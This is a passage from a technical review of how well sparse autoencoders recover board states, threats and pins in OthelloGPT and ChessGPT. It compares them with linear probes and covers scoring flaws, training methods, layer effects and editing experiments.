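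Comparison with a random network also cannot reveal shortcuts that the trained network has learned. Chess transcripts mark a check with a "+", and *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports that when this character was missing, almost none of the latents that had been good predictors of check still fired. The SAE on the random network had a coverage of only 0.13 for check, so the comparison alone would suggest that the trained network's latents detected check from the position of the pieces.

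The other reference point is a linear probe trained with labels on the same layer. If both the probe and the dictionary miss a property, the reason may be that the activations don't contain it in linear form, not a flaw in the dictionary. If only the dictionary misses it, the activations contain the information, but the latents don't represent it in the form the score requires. The probe scored 0.98 on both measures for chess and 0.99 on both for Othello.

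A faithful dictionary could score below these figures. The probe can combine all 512 coordinates to read each property, but coverage allows the dictionary only one latent per property. A dictionary of the network's own variables would therefore score below the probe wherever those variables are mixtures of board facts, such as sums or differences.

### Is 0.667 the highest possible Othello coverage?

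Cao and colleagues describe a flaw in the evaluation software released with the 2024 study. According to their appendix, the software averages Othello coverage over 192 properties, one for each square and each of the states "mine", "theirs" and "empty". It also masks the empty squares, so 64 of the properties can only score zero. A perfect dictionary would therefore have a coverage of

(128 × 1 + 64 × 0) / 192 = 0.667

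The 2024 paper defines 128 Othello properties, and its formula divides by the number of properties, so the maximum coverage should be 1. The best Othello coverage it reports is 0.52. If the software divided by 192 instead, the maximum was 128/192 = 0.667, and the corrected value is 0.52 × 192/128 = 0.78. The probe's score in the same table is 0.99, which is above 0.667, so it cannot have been calculated that way. Either 0.52 is correct as printed, or the table puts the dictionary and the probe on different scales and makes the gap between them look much larger than it is.

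Some evidence supports the second possibility. Cao and colleagues' comparison included SAEs released with the 2024 study, and the highest coverage they found was also close to 0.5. They kept the uncorrected scale so their results could be compared with the earlier ones.

The random network's score fits as well. A latent that is always on has perfect recall, and its precision is the share p of positions in which the property holds, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p). Averaged over a game, the player to move owns a given Othello square in about 27% of positions, which gives an F1 score of roughly 0.4. Any dictionary with a latent that is almost always on should therefore have a coverage of at least about 0.4 over 128 properties, or 0.27 if the sum is divided by 192. The published figure for the random network is 0.27. However, the SAEs trained on that network may not have had such a latent.

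Neither point settles which divisor produced the published figure, so the best Othello coverage could be 0.52 or 0.78. This uncertainty should not affect board reconstruction, because a masked property is never true, no latent can have it as a label, and F1 ignores cases correctly marked absent.

The chess list could cause a smaller error of the same kind. Pawns never stand on the first or last rank, so 32 of the 768 properties can never be true. Counting them as zeros would limit chess coverage to 736/768, or about 0.96. The probe's published score of 0.98 is above that limit, so at least the probe's average cannot have counted them as zeros.

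## How much of the board do dictionaries recover?

Combining many latents from the best dictionaries can recover most of an Othello or chess board. Single latents recover much less, because few of them track one piece on one square. Linear probes did better than dictionaries in the experiments that scored both methods the same way.

### Nine board facts out of 180

In an early 2024 experiment, which Cao and colleagues cite, researchers counted how many facts about the board had their own latent. They trained a new copy of OthelloGPT and fitted linear probes for 192 facts, one for each combination of a square and a state ("empty", "mine" or "theirs"). The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 for 180 facts, all but the 12 about the four central squares. The researchers then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 6 and looked for single latents that identified one of the facts with an AUROC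 above 0.9.

Latents were found for only nine facts about the board, each of which was that a particular square was empty. Coverage and board reconstruction leave out empty squares, so none of the nine would count towards either. The best latent for a disc's owner had an AUROC of 0.86, but it tracked a corner, where a disc can never change colour. Away from the corners, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.83.

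At readers' suggestion, the researchers tried earlier layers and gave the encoder and decoder separate weights (the first SAE had used one matrix for both). The count rose to 33 of 180. Layers 2 to 4 had the most good latents, and separating the weights added a few more.

The network was a poor copy of OthelloGPT. It was trained on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for OthelloGPT. Its probes got 10% of squares wrong. The SAE might therefore have missed facts that the network represented badly. The SAE was also trained on only 100,000 games, and one reader suspected that it needed 10 or 100 times more data.

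However, another team wrote in the comments that they had trained SAEs of several widths on the original OthelloGPT, also at layer 6, and got extremely similar results. A weak network is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The team did not write up the experiment, so there are no figures to compare.

A follow-up in June 2024 kept the weaker network, moved to layer 3 and varied how the SAE enforces sparsity. The standard penalty produced 29 good latents, close to the earlier 33, and an SAE with no penalty produced one. TopK produced 34. The best result was 45, from a "leaky" TopK that shrinks the weaker latents to small values instead of setting them to zero. The experimenter chose the settings partly by educated guesses and did not regard the results as strong evidence against the standard penalty.

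### Results for fully trained networks

Karvonen and colleagues used well-trained networks for both games. They trained SAEs with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, each on 300 million tokens. The table compares the SAEs' best scores on piece locations with the scores of linear probes and of SAEs trained on random networks.

| Score | SAE, random network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
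| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores are high for the trained networks and very low for the random ones. The gap between the dictionaries and the probe is larger than it looks. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.95 on an Othello board with 40 discs means that the rebuilt board is missing two discs and has two wrong entries. The probe's score of 0.99 means an average of 0.4 of each. For a chess position with 20 pieces away from their starting squares, a score of 0.85 means three missing pieces and three wrong entries, compared with 0.4 of each for the probe.

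Coverage is much lower, and in Othello it is also closer to the random baseline, at 0.52 against 0.27. (The maximum for Othello may be 0.667 instead of 1, because of the possible scoring flaw that Cao and colleagues describe.) Coverage can average near 0.5 without half the properties having a perfect latent, because even a latent that is always on has an F1 score of about 0.4 for a typical Othello square. The 2024 count would ignore that latent because its AUROC is 0.5, so a dictionary can have few good latents by that count and still have middling coverage.

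Each figure is the best that any of the SAEs achieved, and the best coverage and best reconstruction may come from different SAEs. The chess figures are also less certain than they appear in the table. For chess piece locations at the same layer, an appendix lists best scores of 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, while the main table lists 0.48 and 0.85. The probe's score is 0.98 in both places. If the lower figures are right, the dictionaries miss far more of the chess board than the main table indicates.

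### p-annealing and wider dictionaries

The standard SAE penalty adds up the strengths of the latents, so training can lower it by making every active latent a little weaker. The reconstruction then comes out too small, a problem known as shrinkage. Karvonen and colleagues compared two remedies. One was an existing design, the Gated SAE, which uses separate calculations to decide whether a latent is on and how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first. The other was their own method, p-annealing, which keeps the standard design and gradually changes the penalty during training:

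penalty = λ Σᵢ fᵢᵖ

When p = 1, this is the ordinary sum of strengths. As p approaches 0, every active latent adds about the same amount however strong it is, so the sum approaches L0, the number of active latents. For example, one latent at strength 4 and four latents at strength 1 both receive a penalty of 4λ when p = 1. When p = 0.2, the penalty falls to about 1.3λ for the single latent but stays at 4λ for the four, which pushes training toward the sparser option.

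Starting with a low p makes training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution, so the researchers kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 of roughly 36,600 steps and then lowered it steadily to 0.2. Because changing p also changes the size of the penalty, they used recent activations to keep adjusting λ so that the penalty's strength stayed roughly constant.

In both games, p-annealing improved standard SAEs on coverage and on the label-free measures. It also reduced shrinkage about as much as gating did. It is less clear whether p-annealing outperforms Gated SAEs. According to the paper's introduction, the two perform about equally on both the old and the new measures, but one passage in the results reports clear improvements from p-annealing on the board scores. In chess, some Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered than p-annealed ones with similar coverage. A Gated SAE needs 50% more computation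 each time it processes an activation, so p-annealing would still be preferable if the two were equal in quality. The researchers also trained SAEs that combined the two methods.

The board scores also revealed differences between dictionaries that scored alike on metrics computed without labels. SAEs with 4,096 latents did as well as those with 8,192 on a plot of loss recovered against L0, but the larger SAEs had better coverage and board reconstruction, as the researchers had expected from their greater capacity.

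Part of this advantage could come from how the scores are calculated. Coverage uses the best latent for each property, so a dictionary with twice as many latents has twice as many chances of a lucky match. A larger dictionary can also hold more of the narrow latents that can raise reconstruction. Comparing the two widths on a random network would help measure the effect of luck, but the published baseline gives only the best score for each game.

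The new scores otherwise agreed with the old ones. Both were highest around the bend in the plot of loss recovered against L0, where using more latents begins to improve predictions only slightly. The researchers also found that SAEs in this region had the most interpretable latents when inspected by hand. This supports the common practice of choosing an SAE from that part of the curve when no answer key is available.

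### Eight designs at similar sparsity

Cao and colleagues compared more designs, eight in all, in their 2026 work on detecting illegal moves. Each dictionary had 8,192 latents and was trained on the original OthelloGPT's residual stream after the sixth layer. Four designs were the standard and Gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing. Two more were TopK and BatchTopK, which fixes the total number of active latents across a batch but lets the number vary between inputs. The last two were SpaDE, which activates latents according to how close the input is to a learned prototype, and a new variant of SpaDE that measures closeness by angle.

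With each design's default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so comparing the designs at those settings would have mixed the effect of design with the effect of sparsity. Cao and colleagues therefore chose dictionaries with similar L0. They first found the best configuration of each design, judged by an average of coverage, reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained. The mean L0 of these eight configurations was about 219, and for each design they chose the dictionary with the L0 closest to that mean. The chosen dictionaries had L0 values from 184 to 260.

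Even among dictionaries with the same width and similar L0, reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The score measures how much of the board can be recovered from a dictionary's reliable latents.

The designs do not account for all of the spread. Five of the dictionaries came from the set that Karvonen and colleagues released and were trained on raw activations. Cao and colleagues trained the other three (BatchTopK and the two versions of SpaDE) on centred and rescaled activations. They encoded each input in the form that the dictionary was trained on, but the differences in training remain. Each design was also represented by only one dictionary, whose L0 may have been far from the best for that design. The angle-based SpaDE could not reach the target L0, because its L0 never rose above about 183.

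An L0 of 219 is also high for this task. A dictionary with one latent for each square and state would need only 64 active latents to describe the whole board, including the empty squares. The matched dictionaries used more than three times that number, in a space of 512 dimensions. Some of these latents presumably track things other than the board, such as which moves are legal. Still, the ranking of designs could change at a lower L0, where fewer latents have to reconstruct the same activation.

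### What changes from layer to layer

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained their own OthelloGPT and fitted SAEs to all eight layers, with ten random seeds. For each seed, they took the 50 latents that best tracked the state of a square, counting only those with an AUROC above 0.7, and mapped the squares these latents tracked. In layer 1, these were mostly corners and edges. Central squares, where discs flip often, also appeared in layers 2 and 4. Linear probe accuracy rose with depth.

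In the same study, Du and colleagues looked for latents that track stable discs, which nobody can flip for the rest of the game. Latents with an AUROC above 0.8 were most common in layers 2 to 4. In one run, a single layer-2 latent passed this threshold for 24 different squares. Such a latent may instead track how late in the game it is, which would also predict stability on many squares because more discs become stable as the game goes on. Du and colleagues note that the results varied between seeds and that the latents might represent simpler patterns, such as discs on edges and corners.

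Some of their labels may also be wrong, because the rule as they describe it counts any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, whatever its colour. A white disc next to a black corner would therefore count, although black can still capture it by playing on its other side.

Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs give more distinct and robust insights than linear probes, but they did not score the two methods on the same task. Their SAE maps show which squares the latents classify well, while their probe maps show how many neurons point in a direction similar to the probe's. The difference between the maps therefore does not show that a dictionary recovers more of the board than a probe does.

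To measure coverage, researchers start from a board property and look for a matching latent. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did the reverse, looking for a rule that matched each latent in a network that played Othello on a 6×6 board. For every latent, Zhang fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the game, to predict when the latent would fire. The share of SAE latents that a tree predicted with an F1 score above 0.99 fell from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the sixth. For transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations, the share fell from 58.1% to 1.8%.

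Replacing parts of the network with these dictionaries barely changed its accuracy on legal moves, which stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%. Zhang argues from this that the unexplained latents reflect the network's own representations rather than poorly trained dictionaries. In the larger networks too, single latents matched the board better in the middle layers than in the late ones, even though probes were more accurate in the late layers.

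### Editing the board through a dictionary

A dictionary could also help change what a network represents. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested this on their own 12-layer chess network in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, published in the journal *AI*. The network reads each move as a starting square and a destination, and 99.9% of the moves it recommends are legal. They trained one Gated SAE per layer, with 12,288 latents and an average L0 of about 14.

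They first measured how well probes could read the board from the latents. Ordinary linear probes classified up to 95% of squares correctly, with the best results in layers 6 to 8. Probes trained on the SAE's latents peaked at 88%, in layer 10. These figures include empty squares, so even a probe on the network's input vectors, before any layer has processed them, gets 78%. In the paper's results table, the SAE-based probes were level with this baseline or within a point of it up to layer 5 and above it from layer 6 onwards, although the paper's text describes most of them as worse than the baseline.

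For the editing test, Davis and colleagues took the piece that the network most wanted to move and tried to delete it from the internal board. They did this by subtracting a direction for that piece on that square from the residual stream. They then measured how much probability the network gave to moves that would be legal without the piece. They compared three sources for the direction:

- an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream
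- a linear probe on the SAE's latents, converted back into a residual-stream direction through the decoder
- the difference between the SAE's average latents with and without the piece present.

The ordinary probe raised the legal share to 88.8%, while both SAE-based directions left it at about 41%. The paper's abstract reports this as a 41% success rate, but the network scores 41.0% with no edit, because it often puts some probability on moves by other pieces. The SAE-based edits barely improved on that baseline. With hundreds of thousands of trials, the improvement was statistically significant, but Davis and colleagues considered it too small to be useful.

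The direction of the ordinary probe's edits mattered, not just their size. Edits along the probe's direction left the network's top move unchanged 0.05% of the time, compared with 98.75% for a random direction of the same length. Edits with the ordinary probe worked best in layers 3 to 7 and became less effective in later layers, even though the probe read the board most accurately in layers 7 and 8. These results by layer appear in a January 2026 preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) but not in the journal version.

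This is strong evidence against these particular SAEs as editing tools, but weaker evidence against dictionaries in general. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, so with 14 latents active on average, there are too few for one per piece until more than half the pieces have been captured. The SAEs also lost some information the network uses, since running the network on their reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.25 on average. Davis and colleagues used the same edit strength for every direction, and the SAE-based directions might have needed a different one.

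Zhang's results on the smaller Othello board were more favourable. In six experiments, Zhang changed selected latents directly, instead of using a probe to combine them into one direction, and the changes affected the network's predictions. One experiment altered the board state through SAE latents in layer 4. A dictionary may therefore contain some latents that work for editing without providing a usable direction for every piece and square.

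### Is any design clearly better?

The best-supported conclusion about design is that a standard SAE with a fixed penalty can be improved. Karvonen and colleagues found that p-annealing raised coverage in both chess and Othello, and several other methods also produced more good latents in the June 2024 experiment. But the chess and Othello results come from one team and one layer of each network. The evidence that wider dictionaries do better comes from the same study, which tested only two widths.

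The evidence does not support a ranking of the newer designs. TopK recovered the most directions in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, but it made latents much harder to interpret in Zhang's early trials on 6×6 Othello. Zhang attributes this to TopK activating the same number of latents on every input, which gives simple positions extra latents that carry little information. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* found similar board scores for five designs, whereas Cao and colleagues found a twofold difference in reconstruction among eight. The gap between 0.464 and 0.938 shows that the choice of dictionary matters, but training data, input scaling and chance could account for some of it.

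The best design may also depend on the task. Cao and colleagues used the same eight dictionaries to detect illegal moves from how far the latents changed between one move and the next. The Gated SAE did best, with an AUROC of about 0.75. The raw activations scored 0.68, and some of the other dictionaries did no better than that.

The choice of layer affects all of these comparisons. Nearly all the published coverage and reconstruction scores for OthelloGPT and ChessGPT come from the residual stream after the sixth layer. The early Othello experiments found more single-square latents in layers 2 to 4, so coverage could be higher there. A design that does well after the sixth layer may also not be the best in earlier layers.

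## Why do dictionaries miss squares that a probe can read?

Linear probes can read almost every square of the board from OthelloGPT, yet few dictionary latents track a single square. There are four main explanations. The sparsity penalty may reward latents that represent several squares at once, a board may have too many facts to count as sparse, the network may not compute with single squares, or the dictionaries may have been poorly trained. If the network does not compute with single squares, a low score for matching them is not evidence of a flaw in the dictionary.

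### Combined latents are cheaper

Suppose the network represents two board facts along perpendicular directions of length 1, and both facts hold. A dictionary with one latent for each fact rebuilds the activation exactly with two strengths of 1, which add up to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions also rebuilds it exactly, with one strength of √2, or about 1.41. The standard penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, so the combined latent lowers the penalty by 0.59λ each time the pair occurs. For k such facts, the sums are k and √k, so using one latent for five discs in a row reduces the penalty from 5λ to 2.24λ.

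The dictionary also has to handle positions where only one of the facts holds. Three latents are enough for this. If x and y are each 1 when a and b hold and 0 otherwise, the latents can be

f₁ = ReLU(x − y)

f₂ = ReLU(y − x)

f₃ = √2 · ReLU(x + y − 1)

Here f₁ fires for a without b, f₂ for b without a, and f₃ for both. If the four possible cases are equally common, the average sum of strengths falls from 1 to (0 + 1 + 1 + 1.41)/4 = 0.85, but this requires one extra latent.

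No latent now tracks a. Both f₁ and f₃ fire only when a holds, but each fires in only half of those cases, so each has an F1 score of 0.67. A separate latent for a would score 1. Board reconstruction is still perfect because a holds whenever either latent fires. Karvonen and colleagues found this pattern of high reconstruction and much lower coverage in real dictionaries.

The need for extra latents limits how far this can go. Othello's 128 disc facts form 8,064 pairs that could hold together, so a dictionary with a latent for every fact and every pair would need 8,192 latents, which happens to be the size of the larger dictionaries in the board-game studies. The 333,312 possible groups of three discs are far too many to represent this way. A combined latent is therefore worthwhile only if its group recurs often and the latent wouldn't be more useful for something else, such as reducing reconstruction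 error elsewhere.

Many groups of same-coloured discs recur in Othello because each move turns at least one line of discs to a single colour. In the early 2024 experiment that first found latents for only nine board facts, one latent fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and fired more weakly when E2 to E6 were all white.

Combining two latents reduces the penalty less if their directions overlap. For two directions with cosine similarity c, the combined latent's penalty is √(2 + 2c), which is 1.73 when c is 0.5. Lee and colleagues found that neighbouring squares had similar vectors in their probe, so combining neighbours may reduce the penalty less than the perpendicular example suggests.

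A different penalty would not remove the incentive to combine latents. With p-annealing's final value of p = 0.2, the penalty is still 2 for two separate latents but only about 1.07 for the combined one. In a TopK dictionary, a combined latent frees one of the k places for another latent. If this incentive were the main problem, methods that count active latents should find fewer single squares than the standard penalty does.

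The June 2024 follow-up, *Alternative Sparsity Methods*, found the opposite. The standard penalty produced 29 good single-square latents, a penalty that approximated the number of active latents produced 38, and a method that chose how many latents to keep for each input produced 43. The ranking is uncertain, but it does not support the idea that the incentive to combine squares explains most of the misses. Some pressure towards sparsity is still necessary, because without it many other sets of directions rebuild the activations equally well. The SAE with no penalty did far worse.

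### A board is dense

Dictionary learning assumes that only a few features are active at a time. In Othello, every square is empty, mine or theirs, so exactly 64 of the 192 possible facts hold in every position. If we count only discs, the number rises from 5 after the first move to as many as 64 at the end.

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied a small Othello network whose residual stream is 128 numbers wide. They trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 latents on what each attention and neuron layer adds to the stream. For some of the later neuron layers, the number of active latents (L0) came close to 128. Since 128 coordinates already describe any activation in that space, these dictionaries hardly simplified it. He and colleagues give 10 to 20 active latents as the usual number for a language-model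 layer with 512 neurons.

He and colleagues attribute the difference largely to Othello itself, which is a much simpler world than language but has denser features. Their latents also fired more often as the board filled up. However, they suspected that they had set the sparsity penalty too low, because reconstruction was nearly perfect and about 75% of the latents in each dictionary never fired. That leaves roughly 256 working latents, so a dictionary with an L0 near 128 had about half of them active at once. A stronger penalty would have lowered L0 but also reduced accuracy somewhat, so we can't tell from this experiment how many latents are needed to represent an Othello position.

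Density would do the most harm if researchers allowed too few latents to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on artificial activations with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature correctly. One with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them, but in one with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together. Features that tended to occur together were combined in the same latents, and features that tended to exclude each other entered with opposite signs.

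More training would not have fixed the mixtures. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

The chess dictionaries that Davis and colleagues used for editing had only about 14 active latents, so they may well have had this problem. The Othello dictionaries probably did not, at least if they only had to describe the board. The early 2024 SAE had about 122 active latents, and the eight dictionaries that Cao and colleagues compared had about 219, both well above 64. But the residual stream also carries information about past moves, flips and legal moves, and nobody knows how many features that adds.

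*Sparse but Wrong* offers a way to estimate the right L0 without labels. In the artificial data, the average overlap between latent directions was lowest at the true L0. Researchers could use board scores to check whether this also works for OthelloGPT.

Another comparison related to density, from *Alternative Sparsity Methods*, is not decisive. The SAE with 38 good latents had about a third of its latents above a strength of 1 on a typical input, while the one with 43 had fewer than 4% above 0.01. The two SAEs had similar numbers of good latents despite very different levels of activity.

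The other comparison is with chess, where pieces occupy at most 32 of the 64 squares. *Alternative Sparsity Methods* predicted that dictionaries would find more single-square latents in chess, because the rules of Othello make lines of one colour common. Karvonen and colleagues' best coverage was about the same in both games. Equal coverage may still support the prediction, because a latent that is always on scores close to zero for a particular chess piece on a particular square, but much higher for a typical Othello square. However, the possible scoring flaw may have made the Othello figure too low, which would weaken that support.

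### The network may compute with patterns

The best guess in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) was that the network works out the board and the legal moves using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The paper traced one rule through the first two layers. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The shift is sometimes wrong because B4 or C4 may be "mine", in which case later layers correct it. The rule changes three squares together, so a single latent for all three would describe this step well.

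Legal moves also depend on patterns, because each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. They found 610 neurons that each detected, with an F1 score above 0.99, a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns. Including neurons linked to several moves and lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 raised this to 90.6%. Switching off one neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm.

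In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A tree can be read as a rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees' predictions, but accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

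Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their rules describe. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons matched to one pattern, then looked at positions where only one of the two patterns was present. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the targeted pattern and 0.76% of those with the other. Even with the targeted pattern, the probability usually stayed above that threshold, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of other mechanisms that their trees miss.

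Karvonen and colleagues trained their dictionaries just after this layer (the sixth, counting from 0), so the activations include the pattern neurons' output as well as the board state. A dictionary with latents for the patterns could describe the network accurately and still have low coverage.

Differences between layers support this explanation. He and colleagues found latents for the state of particular squares mainly in the middle layers of their network, and latents for legal moves in the last layer. In a comment on the early 2024 experiment, another researcher reported similar results from the original OthelloGPT, with more single-square latents in the middle layers and more latents for small groups of nearby squares in later layers. We would expect this if the network first computes the board state and then uses it to find legal moves. But even in the middle layers, some of the latents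 He and colleagues found represented groups of squares, including one that represented six.

Using a 6×6 board, Zhang investigated why decision trees failed to explain some latents. To test whether a single tree was too simple, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. A single tree was enough for more than 70% of latents. For another 13–20%, the list of board facts available to the trees did not describe what the latent detected. A longer list might explain these latents, which suggests that the answer key is at least incomplete.

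Later layers still seem to use the states of single squares, alongside patterns. A neuron that detects a three-square pattern needs information about the state of those squares. Singh and colleagues could identify which squares a neuron reads by comparing its input weights with the probes' directions, and edits along such directions change the predicted moves as the rules require.

Singh and colleagues also checked whether the network holds a second linear copy of the board. They removed each square's probe directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they describe as no better than random, and they concluded that the representation is unique. But always answering "empty" would be right for about 47% of squares, so the new probes may not have been the best possible. If their conclusion holds, latents that describe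 the board must use the same directions as the probe, though they may divide them up differently.

### How much is poor training?

The rise from 9 to 33 board facts in the early 2024 experiment partly supports the view that the first dictionary was poor. But most of the improvement came from the choice of layer, which fits the pattern explanation equally well.

More training data has not closed the gap between SAEs and probes. Karvonen and colleagues trained each SAE on about 14 times as much data as the early experiment used, and on a far better network, but their best coverage of Othello was still well below the probe's. A hundred times as much data might have a larger effect.

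Chance doesn't explain the missed squares well either. In the early experiment, ten SAEs trained with different random seeds tended to find latents for the same squares, mostly in the corners and the ring around the centre. If training had failed at random, the squares should have varied more between seeds.

Zhang argues against poor training as the explanation because the 6×6 network stayed accurate with the dictionaries in place. That accuracy rules out dictionaries that lose a lot of information, but not mixed latents. The three latents in the two-fact example lose no information, yet none of them tracks either fact.

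### Whose concepts should a dictionary find?

Commenters on the early 2024 experiment disagreed about whether missing the squares counts as a failure. One reader argued that researchers do not get to choose the network's concepts, and that SAEs are attractive because they need no labels and can find things nobody expected. We may know the true features of a toy model, but a square is not a true feature of OthelloGPT just because a probe can read it. We would need to know much more about how the network computes its moves to expect a latent for each square. The reader also pointed out that the penalty favours latents for combinations, and predicted that several latents together would classify the board well.

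The experimenter agreed that the network's concepts might differ from ours but thought this made the result more important. A network might have one set of concepts that people understand and another that they don't. An SAE could then find many interpretable latents and still miss the human concepts, and the same could happen in a much more capable AI system that people need to understand. The squares were a good test because researchers had named them in advance and knew a probe could read them. After the reader objected that the report claimed too much, the experimenter softened its wording but kept the main point.

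The prediction about combinations was right, since Karvonen and colleagues could rebuild most of an Othello board from many latents. But they needed the real boards to label those latents, and anyone with those labels can train a probe, which works better. Without them, a researcher would see latents for hundreds of patterns and have no easy way to tell which of them together meant "my disc is on d3". The experimenter's worry therefore applies most strongly to unlabelled concepts, which dictionaries are supposed to help find.

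The low count cannot show that the SAE missed the network's true features unless those features are single squares.

### What would settle the question?

Editing the network is not enough to show whether it treats a pair of squares as a unit. If a latent's direction is the sum of the directions for the two squares, raising the latent has the same effect as raising both squares separately, so the edit would work either way.

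A more useful test would compare average activations in four kinds of position, with both facts true, only a, only b, and neither:

interaction = x(a and b) − x(a only) − x(b only) + x(neither)

If the network only adds up separate directions for a and b, the interaction is zero, and a dictionary latent for the pair would be a product of the SAE's training. If the network has an additional feature for the pair, the interaction is not zero, and an answer key that lists only squares omits that feature. The positions being compared would have to match in other respects, such as the number of moves played. Even then, an interaction could come from something else that depends on both squares, such as a move that is legal only when both a and b hold.

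Researchers could also keep the network fixed and change the games used to train the SAE. One commenter suggested that SAEs learn runs of discs because runs are common in the data. If so, an SAE trained on positions with fewer runs should learn fewer latents for runs. Latents that reflect the network's own features should change much less, if the new positions still activate those features.

Another option is to build a dictionary by hand, with one latent for each square and state, and compare its training loss with that of a learned dictionary. The hand-built dictionary would also need latents for whatever else the activations contain, or its reconstruction would be worse for reasons unrelated to the board. If it had the lower loss, training had failed to find a better solution. If it had the higher loss, longer training would not help, but the single-square latents could still be the right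 ones. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the true dictionary had a higher loss than a mixed one.

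## Can the test reach threats, rules and plans?

Piece positions are the easiest chess facts to list, but a player also needs to see threats and make plans. The rules define checks, pins and legal moves exactly, so a program can label these as reliably as it labels pieces. Threats are harder to define, and plans are harder still.

### Pins, forks and threats

Karvonen and colleagues' shorter chess list contains 14 kinds of strategic property. Twelve are single facts, such as whether the player can give check. The other two each have one property per square, recording whether the opponent threatens that square or whether the player can legally move to it. They based the list on their own knowledge of chess and on earlier work that looked for human concepts in the chess program AlphaZero. They made no list like this for Othello, because OthelloGPT learned from random moves.

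The table shows the scores for eight of the properties. The last column is for SAEs trained on a network with random weights.

| Property | Linear probe (F1) | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
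| Squares the player can move to | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The two properties with the highest scores, check and en passant, both leave clear signs in the transcript. A "+" marks check, and en passant is possible only if a pawn advanced two squares on the previous move.

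Forks, where one piece attacks two others, and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing its king, depend on the positions of several pieces. Even the probes score below 0.7 on these. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that ChessGPT does not represent them linearly, and leave open whether it represents them at all. The low dictionary scores may therefore be partly due to the network rather than the dictionaries.

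The latents more clearly fail to capture whether the player can give check. The probe scores 0.93, but the best latent scores 0.54, barely above the 0.52 for the random network. A latent that is always on would also score 0.52 if the player could give check in about 35% of positions.

Some latents may detect something narrower than the property on the list. One of the illustrated latents fires on moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin. Pins arise in many other ways, so this latent would have low recall for "there is a pin" even if it had no false positives.

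A longer list needs more definitions, and these involve judgement. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compiled 172 concepts for Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. They count a piece as threatened if it has more attackers than defenders. By this rule, a queen attacked by one pawn and defended by one piece is not threatened, although the opponent would gladly give up a pawn for a queen. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) instead took measures of threats, king safety and mobility from the hand-written evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8, so these measures reflect the judgements of its programmers.

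Imperfect labels can still identify latents that affect a model's moves. Jiao and colleagues collected positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They amplified the SAE latents that best tracked the relevant concept, such as a threat to a particular piece. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random latents raised it to only 16.3%. However, they could amplify up to 100 latents per concept, so the result does not show that any single latent represents a threat.

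### Splitting Leela's network into latents

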